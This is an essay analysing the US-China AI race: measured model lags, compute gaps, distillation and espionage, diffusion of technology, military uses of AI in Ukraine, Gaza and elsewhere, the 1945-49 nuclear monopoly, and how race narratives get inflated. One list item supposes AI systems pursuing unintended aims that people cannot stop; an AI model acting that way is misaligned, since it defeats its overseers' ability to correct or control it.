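A country that wanted to use AI to dominate others would need its lead in AI to last long enough for it to build weapons, equip its forces and act before its rivals adapted. The lead would also have to be useful outside the laboratory. American companies are roughly half a year ahead of Chinese ones, though the gap is much larger or smaller by some measures.

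### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that every model at the top of the index since 2023 had been American. Chinese models reached the same scores an average of seven months later, with lags ranging from four to fourteen months. In May 2026, Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the trained parameters private, and found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind since January. The leading open-weight models were Chinese, so by this measure China's lag was shorter than its seven-month average.

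The four-month figure understates the gap. Epoch measures how long ago closed models had the score that open-weight models have now. The difference in score was 8 points, about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 and its GPT-5.5 of April 2026. OpenAI took more than eight months to make that improvement, so a follower working at the same speed would also need about eight months to reach the current frontier. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, defines the gap as the time one country takes to develop the same capabilities as another, which nobody can know until the second country has caught up.

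The choice of tests matters just as much. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. DeepSeek's own results put it level with American models that were two months old, but CAISI (2026) found that it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek's model scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but scores that close to the maximum leave little room for a gap. On software tasks that CAISI had never published, the scores were 44% and 78%.

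Companies can prepare their models for public tests and may train on the answers, even unintentionally. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. CAISI belongs to the department that runs the chip controls, so it has a stake in the results, but it chose its tests before seeing them.

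On cyber tasks, the lag is similar. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute warned that this did not show whether open-weight models would soon match the jump made by Mythos and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the leading open-weight model in October six to seven months behind.

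In July, the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models at designing web pages and other parts of software that users see. The headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) was typical of the reaction. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model was well behind at hacking. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never took full control of a target, while the best American models did so with 20 of the flaws on average.

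The smallest figure is the 2.7% in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). It comes from the Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese one had 1,464, a difference of 39. The percentage means little, because only differences between scores matter on this kind of scale. If the Arena added 1,000 points to every model, the gap would shrink to 1.6% without changing a single vote. On the usual formula for such ratings, 39 points mean that voters would prefer the American model in

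1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 0.56, or 56% of comparisons.

On CAISI's harder tests, by contrast, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time at a task that DeepSeek's model completes half the time. The top American score in the Arena rose by 98 points in the thirteen months to March, or about 7.5 points a month, so 39 points represent around five months of progress. The Stanford figure is therefore much more consistent with the others than it seems. But a small percentage gap is easy to misread as near parity. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a story in the state newspaper China Daily, described a gap of around 3% as the lowest on record.

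80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests, near the middle of the range.

| Source | What it compares | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, early 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | 8 months |
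| UK AISI | Open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours | Chinese and American models across dozens of tests | 6.5 months |
| Stanford HAI | Votes on chatbot answers, March 2026 | 39 points, or about 5 months |

These comparisons mostly use release dates, but American companies often wait months to release their best models, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead for this reason. The real lead is therefore probably eight or nine months, although nobody outside the companies can check.

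### The gap in computing power

America's lead in computing power is much larger. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. ChinaTalk cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the top American laboratories can use about 16 times as much as Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. An October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis, which Just Security cites, found that the United States controlled about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%, or only about five times as much. That comparison covers the capacity each country controls, whoever uses it, so it is less useful for judging what the leading laboratories can train.

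The Institute for Progress estimated that a sixteenfold advantage should by itself put American laboratories about 13 months ahead, which works out to a little over three months per doubling. But Chinese models trail by only about half of those 13 months, so Chinese companies must be making up the difference in other ways.

### What closes a lead?

One way to narrow a lead is distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Institute for Progress estimates that this gains Chinese companies about six and a half months, as if they had four times as many chips. The evidence for this estimate is scarce and includes DeepSeek's experiments with distilling its own R1 model.

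Chinese companies have tried to distill American models on a large scale. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Anthropic had found three of them using over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. According to Anthropic, Alibaba alone later had more than 151 million exchanges with Claude in three months. Chinese researchers have also studied distillation for military purposes (Jamestown Foundation, *Chinese research details distillation for military use*). American companies call distillation theft when it breaks their terms of service, while Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes it as a widely accepted industry technique. Both descriptions have some truth, because companies routinely distill their own models into smaller ones, as Black Forest Labs did with its image generator (CNAS, 2026).

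American companies have made distillation harder by hiding their models' reasoning and blocking suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has reduced the data Chinese companies can collect by 90% to 99%. But ChinaTalk describes a grey market of resellers in China that sell access to Claude and sometimes sell their customers' conversations. Hiding the reasoning also gives less protection in programming, where a company copying the model can see the finished code and test whether it works. Programming is one of the worst areas for the United States to lose its lead, because it is most of the work in both AI research and hacking.

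A follower that relies on distillation can stay close behind the leader but can't overtake it, because it can only copy what the leader lets people use. ChinaTalk compares China to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind another. A laboratory that waits a few months can buy the same training data more cheaply, read about methods that have already worked and avoid the leader's failed experiments.

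Espionage could close the gap faster. A model's weights are a file, and a thief who copied it would gain all the model's abilities but not the skill to build the next one. There is no public evidence that China has stolen the weights of a leading American model. But in January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit Chinese companies.

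Open-weight models make theft unnecessary, since anyone can download them and study how they work. They help American companies as well as Chinese ones, and they give every other country a model only months behind the best. It also gets cheaper to match an old model as methods improve. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the computing power needed falls sixtyfold each year. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power would then match the leader's current model after

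ln 16 ÷ ln 60 = 0.68 years, or about eight months.

This is close to the lag Epoch and CAISI measured, but a reader of the post objected that the estimate depends heavily on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers used computing power inefficiently. If the requirement fell only threefold each year, Aschenbrenner's estimate of progress in algorithms, the follower would need two and a half years.

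### What could widen it?

The United States is now trying to close several of these routes. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects the lag to reach up to nine months as Chinese companies lose rented chips and access to American models. ChinaTalk estimates a lag of 13 or 14 months if those companies could not follow American work at all. Anthropic claims that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and evasion of the chip controls. Anthropic would profit from such a policy because it sells the models that Chinese companies copy, so its upper figure deserves some suspicion.

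American companies could also lengthen the lead by keeping their best models private. Chinese companies would then have nothing new to distill, but American companies would lose the sales that pay for their chips. A government that wanted the longest possible lead might have to compensate them.

A lead of about a year therefore seems possible, but to keep it, inspectors would have to find smuggled chips and companies would have to block people copying their models as quickly as they opened new accounts, all while China improved its own chips. Unless AI begins to speed up AI research much more than it does now, the United States is unlikely to get so far ahead that it can stop worrying about China.

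### Why inventing a technology is not enough

Even a lasting lead in AI research might matter less than people assume. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies and go to the country that spreads them through the most industries. He criticises the common view that a country rises by dominating a new industry and keeping the profits. Spreading a technology this widely takes decades and depends more on ordinary engineers and technicians than on a few brilliant inventors.

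Ding's best examples are countries that led in invention and still fell behind. In the late nineteenth century, Germany dominated the chemical industry, the most scientific of its time. But the United States trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, spread machine tools through many more industries, and became the stronger economy. From the 1960s to the 1980s, Japan captured much of the world market in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake them. But the United States used computers across more of its economy, and Japan never caught up.

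Electricity shows how long a technology can take to spread. Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but American factories did not get half of their mechanical power from electric motors until about 1920. Their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work before the motors were much use. If AI spreads this slowly, a six-month lead in the best models will hardly matter, and Chinese planners are right to set targets for adoption. But Ding has also argued that China is worse at spreading technologies than at inventing them, so meeting those targets may be hard.

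Ding's theory is limited because it rests mainly on three periods of history and explains how economies grow over decades. The atomic bomb mattered without spreading through the American economy. If AI produced a single weapon as powerful, Ding's examples would be a poor guide.

Even a powerful weapon needs an armed force that can use it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that a state's ability to adopt a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how far the armed forces have to reorganise. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, but its admirals mostly saw carriers as support for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies learned to use them as the main striking force. Expensive, disruptive innovations spread more slowly than cheap ones that fit existing habits, so they give the first user a longer advantage.

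AI is unusual because armies can copy the software cheaply but may find it very hard to reorganise around it. In 2018 Horowitz expected first movers to keep their advantage only briefly with AI that came from commercial companies, and longer with AI that had no civilian use. Most of the best AI has since come from commercial companies. An army's ability to reorganise is therefore a more durable advantage than its models, which supports Mitre's view that adoption matters more than invention.

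### Five ways AGI could change a country's power

CNAS asks what would happen if AGI did arrive, and concludes that having it first "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance." A country would have to find valuable tasks for AGI to do, and AGI would have to do them more cheaply than the alternatives. CNAS proposes five mechanisms through which it could affect the balance of power between the United States and China:

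1. *Economic growth and productive capacity.* A country that could make more with the same number of workers could afford larger armed forces and more aid to its allies.
2. *Influence over the global information environment.* If people everywhere got their news and advice from one country's models, that country could influence what they believed.
3. *New military capabilities.* These might include better weapons, faster planning or more effective cyberattacks.
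4. *Large-scale misalignment or loss of control.* AI systems might pursue aims that their makers did not intend, and people might be unable to stop them.
5. *Downstream political effects.* Mass unemployment, for example, could divide a country and leave its government with less attention and money for competing abroad.

Getting AGI first could therefore weaken a country, because loss of control and political unrest might hurt the leader before anyone else. Economic growth would take years to change the balance of power, and rivals can resist foreign influence by blocking foreign models, as China already does. Only new military capabilities seem able to give one state control over others within months, and they would still have to overcome nuclear deterrence.

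### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

The best reply to Ding is that AI differs from earlier technologies because it can do skilled work. People had to redesign factories around the electric motor, but a capable AI system might help with its own adoption by writing the software that connects it to a company's records, training the staff and doing the work of the engineers whose scarcity has slowed diffusion in the past. Aschenbrenner expects companies to use such systems much like new remote employees, which would require less reorganisation than a new machine.

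Militaries could adopt AI quickly for office work, as the rapid growth in use of the Pentagon's AI platform suggests. But changing how an army fights takes much more than using a chatbot to draft memos. People still have to give AI systems access to secret files and inspect them for safety, and generals have to agree to changes such as giving up a headquarters. Robots might eventually speed up physical work, but people would first have to build them.

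If adoption did become much faster, a short lead would matter more. Suppose two countries each spread AI through their economies at the same steady rate, and one starts six months before the other. If the process takes ten years, the leader is never ahead by more than 5% of the work. If it takes one year, the leader has finished half the work before its rival begins. But the follower would also have AI to help with adoption, perhaps an open-weight model, so it would finish six months after the leader, closing the gap.

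### What have armed forces gained so far?

Recent wars are a better test than any forecast of what AI does for military power. Armies have used it mainly to steer drones and find targets. Most figures for its effects come from the armies or from companies that sell the systems.

In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot just before impact. With *terminal guidance*, the pilot picks a target and software on the drone follows it by camera, even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. A unit would need about seven drones per hit at 15%, but fewer than one and a half at 75%. These figures are not from a controlled trial.

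Both sides also avoid jamming without using AI, by trailing a fibre-optic cable behind the drone. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, but it is another cheaper alternative to AI. Many estimates attribute most casualties in the war to drones. People still fly most drones by hand, so the estimates do not show how much AI has contributed.

Other Ukrainian successes are harder to assess. The defence ministry says that its Avengers software spots 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, but that figure does not show how many detections were correct or led to a strike. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia in trucks and attacked bombers at several airfields. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about 20. Ukraine's security service said that when some drones lost their connection, AI took over, but it is unclear how many hits depended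 on this.

Russia has followed closely behind Ukraine. In 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence reported that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for targets on its own, using an Nvidia computer module that sanctions were meant to keep out of Russia. Neither army has kept a new technique to itself for long, and AI has not enabled either to win the war.

The clearest efficiency gain comes from American exercises. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images and other data and helps staff choose targets. Emelia Probasco of CSET reported in 2024 that about 20 people could do the work of the roughly 2,000 targeting staff used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. AI does not account for all of this hundredfold reduction in staff, since ordinary computers and networks also improved in those twenty years. Maven was also worse than people at recognising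 objects. According to Bloomberg, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow.

Israel used AI to find targets in Gaza much faster, but this did not bring the political result it wanted. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that one system had produced 100 targets in a day, whereas analysts had once found 50 a year. In 2024 the magazine +972, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that another system, Lavender, had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, about one in ten of them wrongly. The army disputed this and described Lavender as a database for checking intelligence. Israel's campaign killed tens of thousands of Palestinians, many of them civilians, but had not destroyed Hamas by the October 2025 ceasefire.

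American forces used large language models in operations in 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that Claude had helped in the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the war with Iran, said that AI tools had cut the time some tasks took from hours or days to seconds. Neither account measured how much AI affected the outcome. Faster targeting can also use up missile stocks faster.

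### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The closest historical precedent for the decisive advantage that some people expect from AI is the US monopoly on the atomic bomb. It lasted four years, seven or eight times as long as the measured US lead in AI.

The atomic bomb helped force Japan's surrender in August 1945, though historians still disagree about whether the Soviet declaration of war mattered more. Japan had already lost most of its navy, and its empire was collapsing. The United States had much less success using the bomb to influence the Soviet Union, which was still strong. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, went to a conference in London that September hoping the bomb would make Soviet diplomats more accommodating. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and the conference ended without agreement.

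In 1946 the United States proposed to give up its atomic bombs once an international authority controlled all atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused, and Washington could not make it accept inspectors. Soviet troops left northern Iran that spring, and Harry Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. The American nuclear monopoly did not prevent a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or Mao's victory in China the following year.

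Stalin even blockaded West Berlin in June 1948. The United States supplied the city by air for almost a year and sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, although these particular aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin did not shoot down the transport planes, and he eventually lifted the blockade. Fear of the bomb did not prevent the blockade, though it may have kept him from going further.

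The monopoly's main benefit was probably security. The United States could bring most of its soldiers home after the war and still promise to defend Western Europe, where the Soviet army was much larger. The monopoly may have prevented a war, but it did not allow the United States to dictate terms to the Soviet Union.

The small number of bombs was one reason. The United States had about nine in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and fifty in 1948, and crews needed days to assemble one. In May 1949 officers led by General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the attack could kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Soviet troops could have overrun much of Western Europe in the meantime. Some Americans argued for attacking before the Soviet Union had its own bomb, but Truman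 would not start such a war.

AI would avoid part of this problem, because a company can copy a model onto thousands of computers in hours, while each bomb needed scarce uranium or plutonium. But factories would still have to build any new weapons the model designed, and a leader might be no more willing than Truman to use them.

American leaders also misjudged how long their lead would last. In 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, which probably saved its scientists a year or two. By the end of 1949 the United States had about 170 bombs and could have made a much more serious threat, but the Soviet Union now had the bomb too.

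## Have the expectations been inflated, and by whom?

Critics of American AI policy believe that Washington is making the opposite of the CIA's mistake in 1949. They think companies, officials and investors exaggerate both how close China is and how much the winner will gain.

An expectation is inflated if people hold it more strongly than the evidence warrants because someone's interest or fear keeps it up. A claim from an interested party may still be true, but it tells a listener less. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 30% chance that China will soon overtake the United States in AI, and then hears an AI executive warn that it will. If executives give this warning 95% of the time when the danger is real and 90% of the time when it isn't (both invented figures), the senator's estimate should rise only to

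(0.3 × 0.95) ÷ (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.90) = 0.31, or 31%.

The senator can almost ignore the warning. But learning that the executive profits from it is no reason to go below 30%.

Critics of the race mostly attack the claim that China is racing to build AGI and has nearly caught up. They could be right about that even if AGI would let its first owner dominate everyone else. Fewer critics attack the idea of a decisive advantage itself. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* does, arguing that AI has no single threshold beyond which a country becomes all-powerful. An essay in Lawfare adds that a country that races ahead often speeds up its competitors, because knowledge of AI leaks. The leaks are a better objection than the lack of a threshold, which is a weak one because Bostrom's definition requires only a large enough lead.

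### Where the story of a race came from

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, made the best-known case against the story that the US and China are racing to AGI in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which he circulated in 2025 and published in a book in 2026. He and Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that American companies are racing each other to AGI and use "the spectre of Chinese AGI" as a justification. Amadori and colleagues quote the bluntest form of the argument, that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win.

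"Fiction" is a strong word for something partly based on fact. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted in an earlier paper with Stephen Cave, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, that the rhetoric also reflected real changes in strategy, including China's ambition to lead the world in AI. China's 2017 plan set that goal, and American alarm largely began with it.

In *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues then studied how technology companies had used the story. One of the four summarised the findings in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".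 In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. He was testifying because the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. His notes for the hearing included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*).

Other studies describe the same pattern. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, traces the use of arms-race talk to oppose regulation back to the mid-2010s. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) reports that industry witnesses at congressional hearings in 2023 and 2024 often invoked rivalry between countries. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, puts more of the responsibility on officials and policy commentators, who treat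 AI as a matter of national security because it also has military uses.

The US-China commission's 2024 call for an AGI Manhattan Project is the clearest case of a recommendation that went beyond its evidence. The commissioners asked for a huge programme to beat a Chinese effort that they had not shown to exist, and Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the evidence behind the recommendation "threadbare". One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the Pentagon, though that doesn't show that he was insincere.

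### Who gains?

AI companies gain most directly from these expectations. Transformer found that OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its March 2025 advice to the White House, including in every policy proposal. OpenAI asked for the freedom to train models on copyrighted material and, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, presented this as necessary to win the AGI race. In the same consultation, Google asked Washington to override state laws on advanced models. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying argument that a country has to give up safety rules to win.

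The argument doesn't always succeed. In 2024 a California bill would have required safety tests for powerful models. Opponents set up a website, with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, claiming that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, but gave other reasons. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to ban state regulation of AI for ten years, and supporters of the ban again invoked China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

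Defence contractors and the Pentagon want the government to buy AI. Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. CSET had earlier estimated that the two countries' armed forces spent about the same. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and the department's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The day after Trump's inauguration, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement addressed to him that read "America Must Win the AI War."

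Investors also profit from high expectations. After publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a fund of the same name, which by 2026 managed more than $1.5 billion and bought mainly shares in energy, chips and data centres. The fund gives him a reason to exaggerate, but someone who sincerely believed his forecast would invest the same way.

Chip makers want governments to see AI as important but not decisive. Nvidia profits when American companies and the Pentagon fear losing, but if Washington concludes that AI is decisive, it will stop Nvidia from selling to China. So the company has argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world", and Huang helped to persuade the Trump administration to allow sales of the H20, according to NUS BizBeat. Anthropic sells no chips and competes with Chinese models, so it benefits if Washington believes AI is decisive. Commercial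 interest therefore explains a lot of talk about AI's importance, but companies have opposing interests in whether governments believe a lead would be decisive.

Politicians gain a cause that both parties support. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Politicians may also find it easier to defend unpopular data centres as a patriotic duty. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* goes further, calling the Chinese threat "nothing more than a performative manipulation" by executives and officials. Self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because Biden's officials imposed chip controls in 2022, before most voters had heard of any of these companies' models, and American chip makers lost a large market as a result.

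Chinese officials and state media have interests of their own. Abiri thinks Beijing also relaxes rules to compete, citing its July 2023 regulations on generative AI, which dropped the draft's general licensing requirement. The regulations kept security assessments and political censorship, so Beijing relaxed the rules only modestly. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that companies slow the development of the most advanced models, China Daily called the proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

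Even critics have ties to the people they criticise. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The same foundation funded work at CSET and RAND, which Transformer's article credits with shaping Biden's policy on China and chips. Excluding every source with a stake in the debate would leave very few, so it makes more sense to check the claims against measurements.

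### The reaction to DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss of any company up to then. Trump called the model a "wake-up call" for American industry, and Marc Andreessen, of Andreessen Horowitz, called it "AI's Sputnik moment".

Much of the shock came from DeepSeek's statement that the final training run of V3, the model underlying R1, cost about $5.6 million. That figure left out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips, but commentators compared it with the whole budgets of American companies. On the Sinica Podcast, Kaiser Kuo blamed the shock on American pride, saying that Americans had come to think of technological innovation as theirs to lead.

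Almost everyone treated DeepSeek as a reason for the policy they already wanted. David Sacks said it proved Trump was right to cancel Biden's safety order. Amodei said it made chip controls more important. He also wrote, within days, that V3 was close in performance to American models seven to ten months older and that its cost was roughly in line with the usual fall in prices. According to Triolo in The Cairo Review, Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic with Amodei, was saying by May that people had over-hyped DeepSeek and that it might become a closer competitor only with much more computing power.

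Amodei's company has an interest in chip controls, but the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI found supports his estimate. DeepSeek showed that a Chinese company could do excellent work with limited computing power, but not that China had caught up. The panic went well beyond the evidence, and Nvidia's shares reached a new record in June 2025.

### Why China keeps looking closer than it is

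American officials can believe that their country is well ahead and still fear losing. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) plays a clip of Bessent saying that China is "trailing substantially", then one of Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, insisting that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Qian argues that six perceptions sustain this fear regardless of test results. Three are about what goes into AI (talent, electricity and data) and three are about its use (commercial success, the popularity of Chinese open-weight models, and diffusion). She thinks people mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for abilities.

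Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, although the return of a few famous researchers from America, such as the founder of Moonshot, gives the impression of an exodus. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for experiments. Qian adds that DeepSeek had only a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. That is weaker evidence for her side, because a company that stays within months of the leaders with so few people must be using them very well.

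China has a larger electricity supply, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and more power can't make up for missing chips. Qian also points out that China has less electricity per person, but this hardly matters for a data centre, which needs spare capacity in one place.

The Chinese state collects a great deal of data about its citizens, but only about 1.1% of the text on the web is in Chinese, and companies such as WeChat's owner don't let rivals collect what users write. Raw data is also becoming less important. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that *pre-training*, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, would fall from 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026. Over the same period, *post-training*, in which developers improve the model with specialised tasks and feedback, would rise from 5% to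 55%. Chinese companies still buy much of the specialised data for post-training.

Qian argues persuasively that these resources would not let China overtake during a months-long slowdown. Over ten years, though, more power stations and engineers could matter a lot.

The three perceptions about use are more accurate. About 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, now start from a Chinese one, according to the Trivium China Podcast. Graham Webster of Stanford argues in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* that each country is ahead for some users. American models can do tasks that Chinese ones can't, but a company that wants to run a strong model on its own computers, without anyone's permission, may be better off with a Chinese one. That kind of lead brings customers and influence, but it would not help China much in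 a race to superintelligence. Fear grows when people mistake success in one kind of competition for success in the other.

This also helps to explain why no lead ever seems large enough, even when the test results are good. China is bound to be doing well in at least one of the six areas.

People who oppose the race can also make China look closer to the US than it is. Asia Society says that China's lag has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three, and concludes that chip controls are failing. Most measurements put the lag at four to eight months. Abiri writes that the gap in performance "collapsed from nine to two percent in thirteen months", but small percentage differences on such scales are a poor measure of how far behind a country is. Supporters of the race want the gap to look small so that Washington will hurry, while opponents want it to look small so that Washington will give up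 on staying ahead.

### Four earlier scares

Governments have overestimated rivals and technologies before, and at considerable expense.

| Episode | Claim | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap, 1957–1961 | The Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962 | About $6 billion added to the US defence budget in 1961, partly because of the Berlin crisis | American intelligence counted 10 to 25 launchers in September 1961 |
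| Fifth Generation project, 1982–1992 | Japan would build computers that reason and converse, and take over the industry | About $400 million from the Japanese government | Working parallel computers that found almost no buyers |
| Strategic Computing Initiative, 1983–1993 | Machines that see, plan and understand speech would keep America ahead | About $1 billion | No general machine intelligence, but progress in parallel computing and speech recognition |
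| Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983–1993 | Defences could make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" | About $30 billion | No working shield |

American fears of a missile gap grew out of a real Soviet achievement, the launch of the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957 on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. American spy planes had photographed only parts of the Soviet Union, so analysts estimated how many missiles its factories could build. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged high estimates by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Senator Stuart Symington, who wanted to be president, got even higher figures from a former aide who had become a vice-president of Convair, the company that built America's Atlas missile. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, but satellite photographs then showed that America had more missiles than the Soviet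 Union.

This is the closest parallel to Qian's argument, because analysts confused a rival's resources with its results. Intercontinental missiles worked and became as important as people had feared, so the analysts' mistake is not evidence against the technology.

Japan's Fifth Generation programme was real, but its technology disappointed. The country's trade ministry funded computers designed for logical reasoning, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that few people needed the specialised ones. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone who wanted it. The loudest American warning had come from Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had co-founded a company selling the same kind of AI. His 1983 book with Pamela McCorduck, *The Fifth Generation*, urged a national response.

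The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, used the Japanese project to help win support for its own Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed, among other things, to build a vehicle that could drive itself across a battlefield. The vehicle slowly followed a test road in Colorado but had trouble with shadows, and DARPA ended the vehicle project. Cars now drive themselves in several cities and phones recognize speech, so the planners correctly predicted what computers would eventually do, but they expected it about thirty years too early, an error large enough to ruin any strategy that depends on being first by a few months.

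The Strategic Defense Initiative relied on several technologies that nobody had built. Edward Teller, a founder of the Livermore weapons laboratory, told officials in 1983 that the laboratory's X-ray laser was about to enter the engineering phase. Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons programme, thought this far too optimistic and tried to correct it. No such laser ever worked as a weapon. Soviet leaders still took the initiative seriously enough that, at the Reykjavik summit in 1986, they made limits on it a condition of deep cuts in nuclear weapons.

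Four cases can't establish how often such fears are justified, especially when people remember them because the fears were wrong. But they show that fear of a rival grows easily when nobody can see what the rival is doing and when the people supplying the figures also sell the remedy. They are a poorer guide to how capable AI will become, because the machines of the 1980s mostly failed to do what their builders had promised, while companies now rely on AI every day for work that skilled people used to do.

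### When the doubters were wrong

Officials have also dismissed technologies that turned out to be very important. In August 1939 Winston Churchill, soon to return to government, assured Britain's air minister that there was no danger of nuclear explosives for several years, which proved accurate, but only just. The American committee on uranium spent $6,000 on its first experiments. When British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb could be built, the committee's chairman, Lyman Briggs, locked their report in his safe without showing it to the other members. As late as 1945, Admiral William Leahy, Harry Truman's chief of staff, told the president "as an expert in explosives" that the bomb would never go off.

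Sceptics about AI have a mixed record. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2023) predicted that research along existing lines would bring only gradual gains in reliability, and warned that impressive results on some tasks can mislead people into expecting general intelligence. Within three years, AI was writing most of the code at a leading AI company. The prediction about reliability has held up better, since people still had to step in during most of the longer tasks that OpenAI's agents completed.

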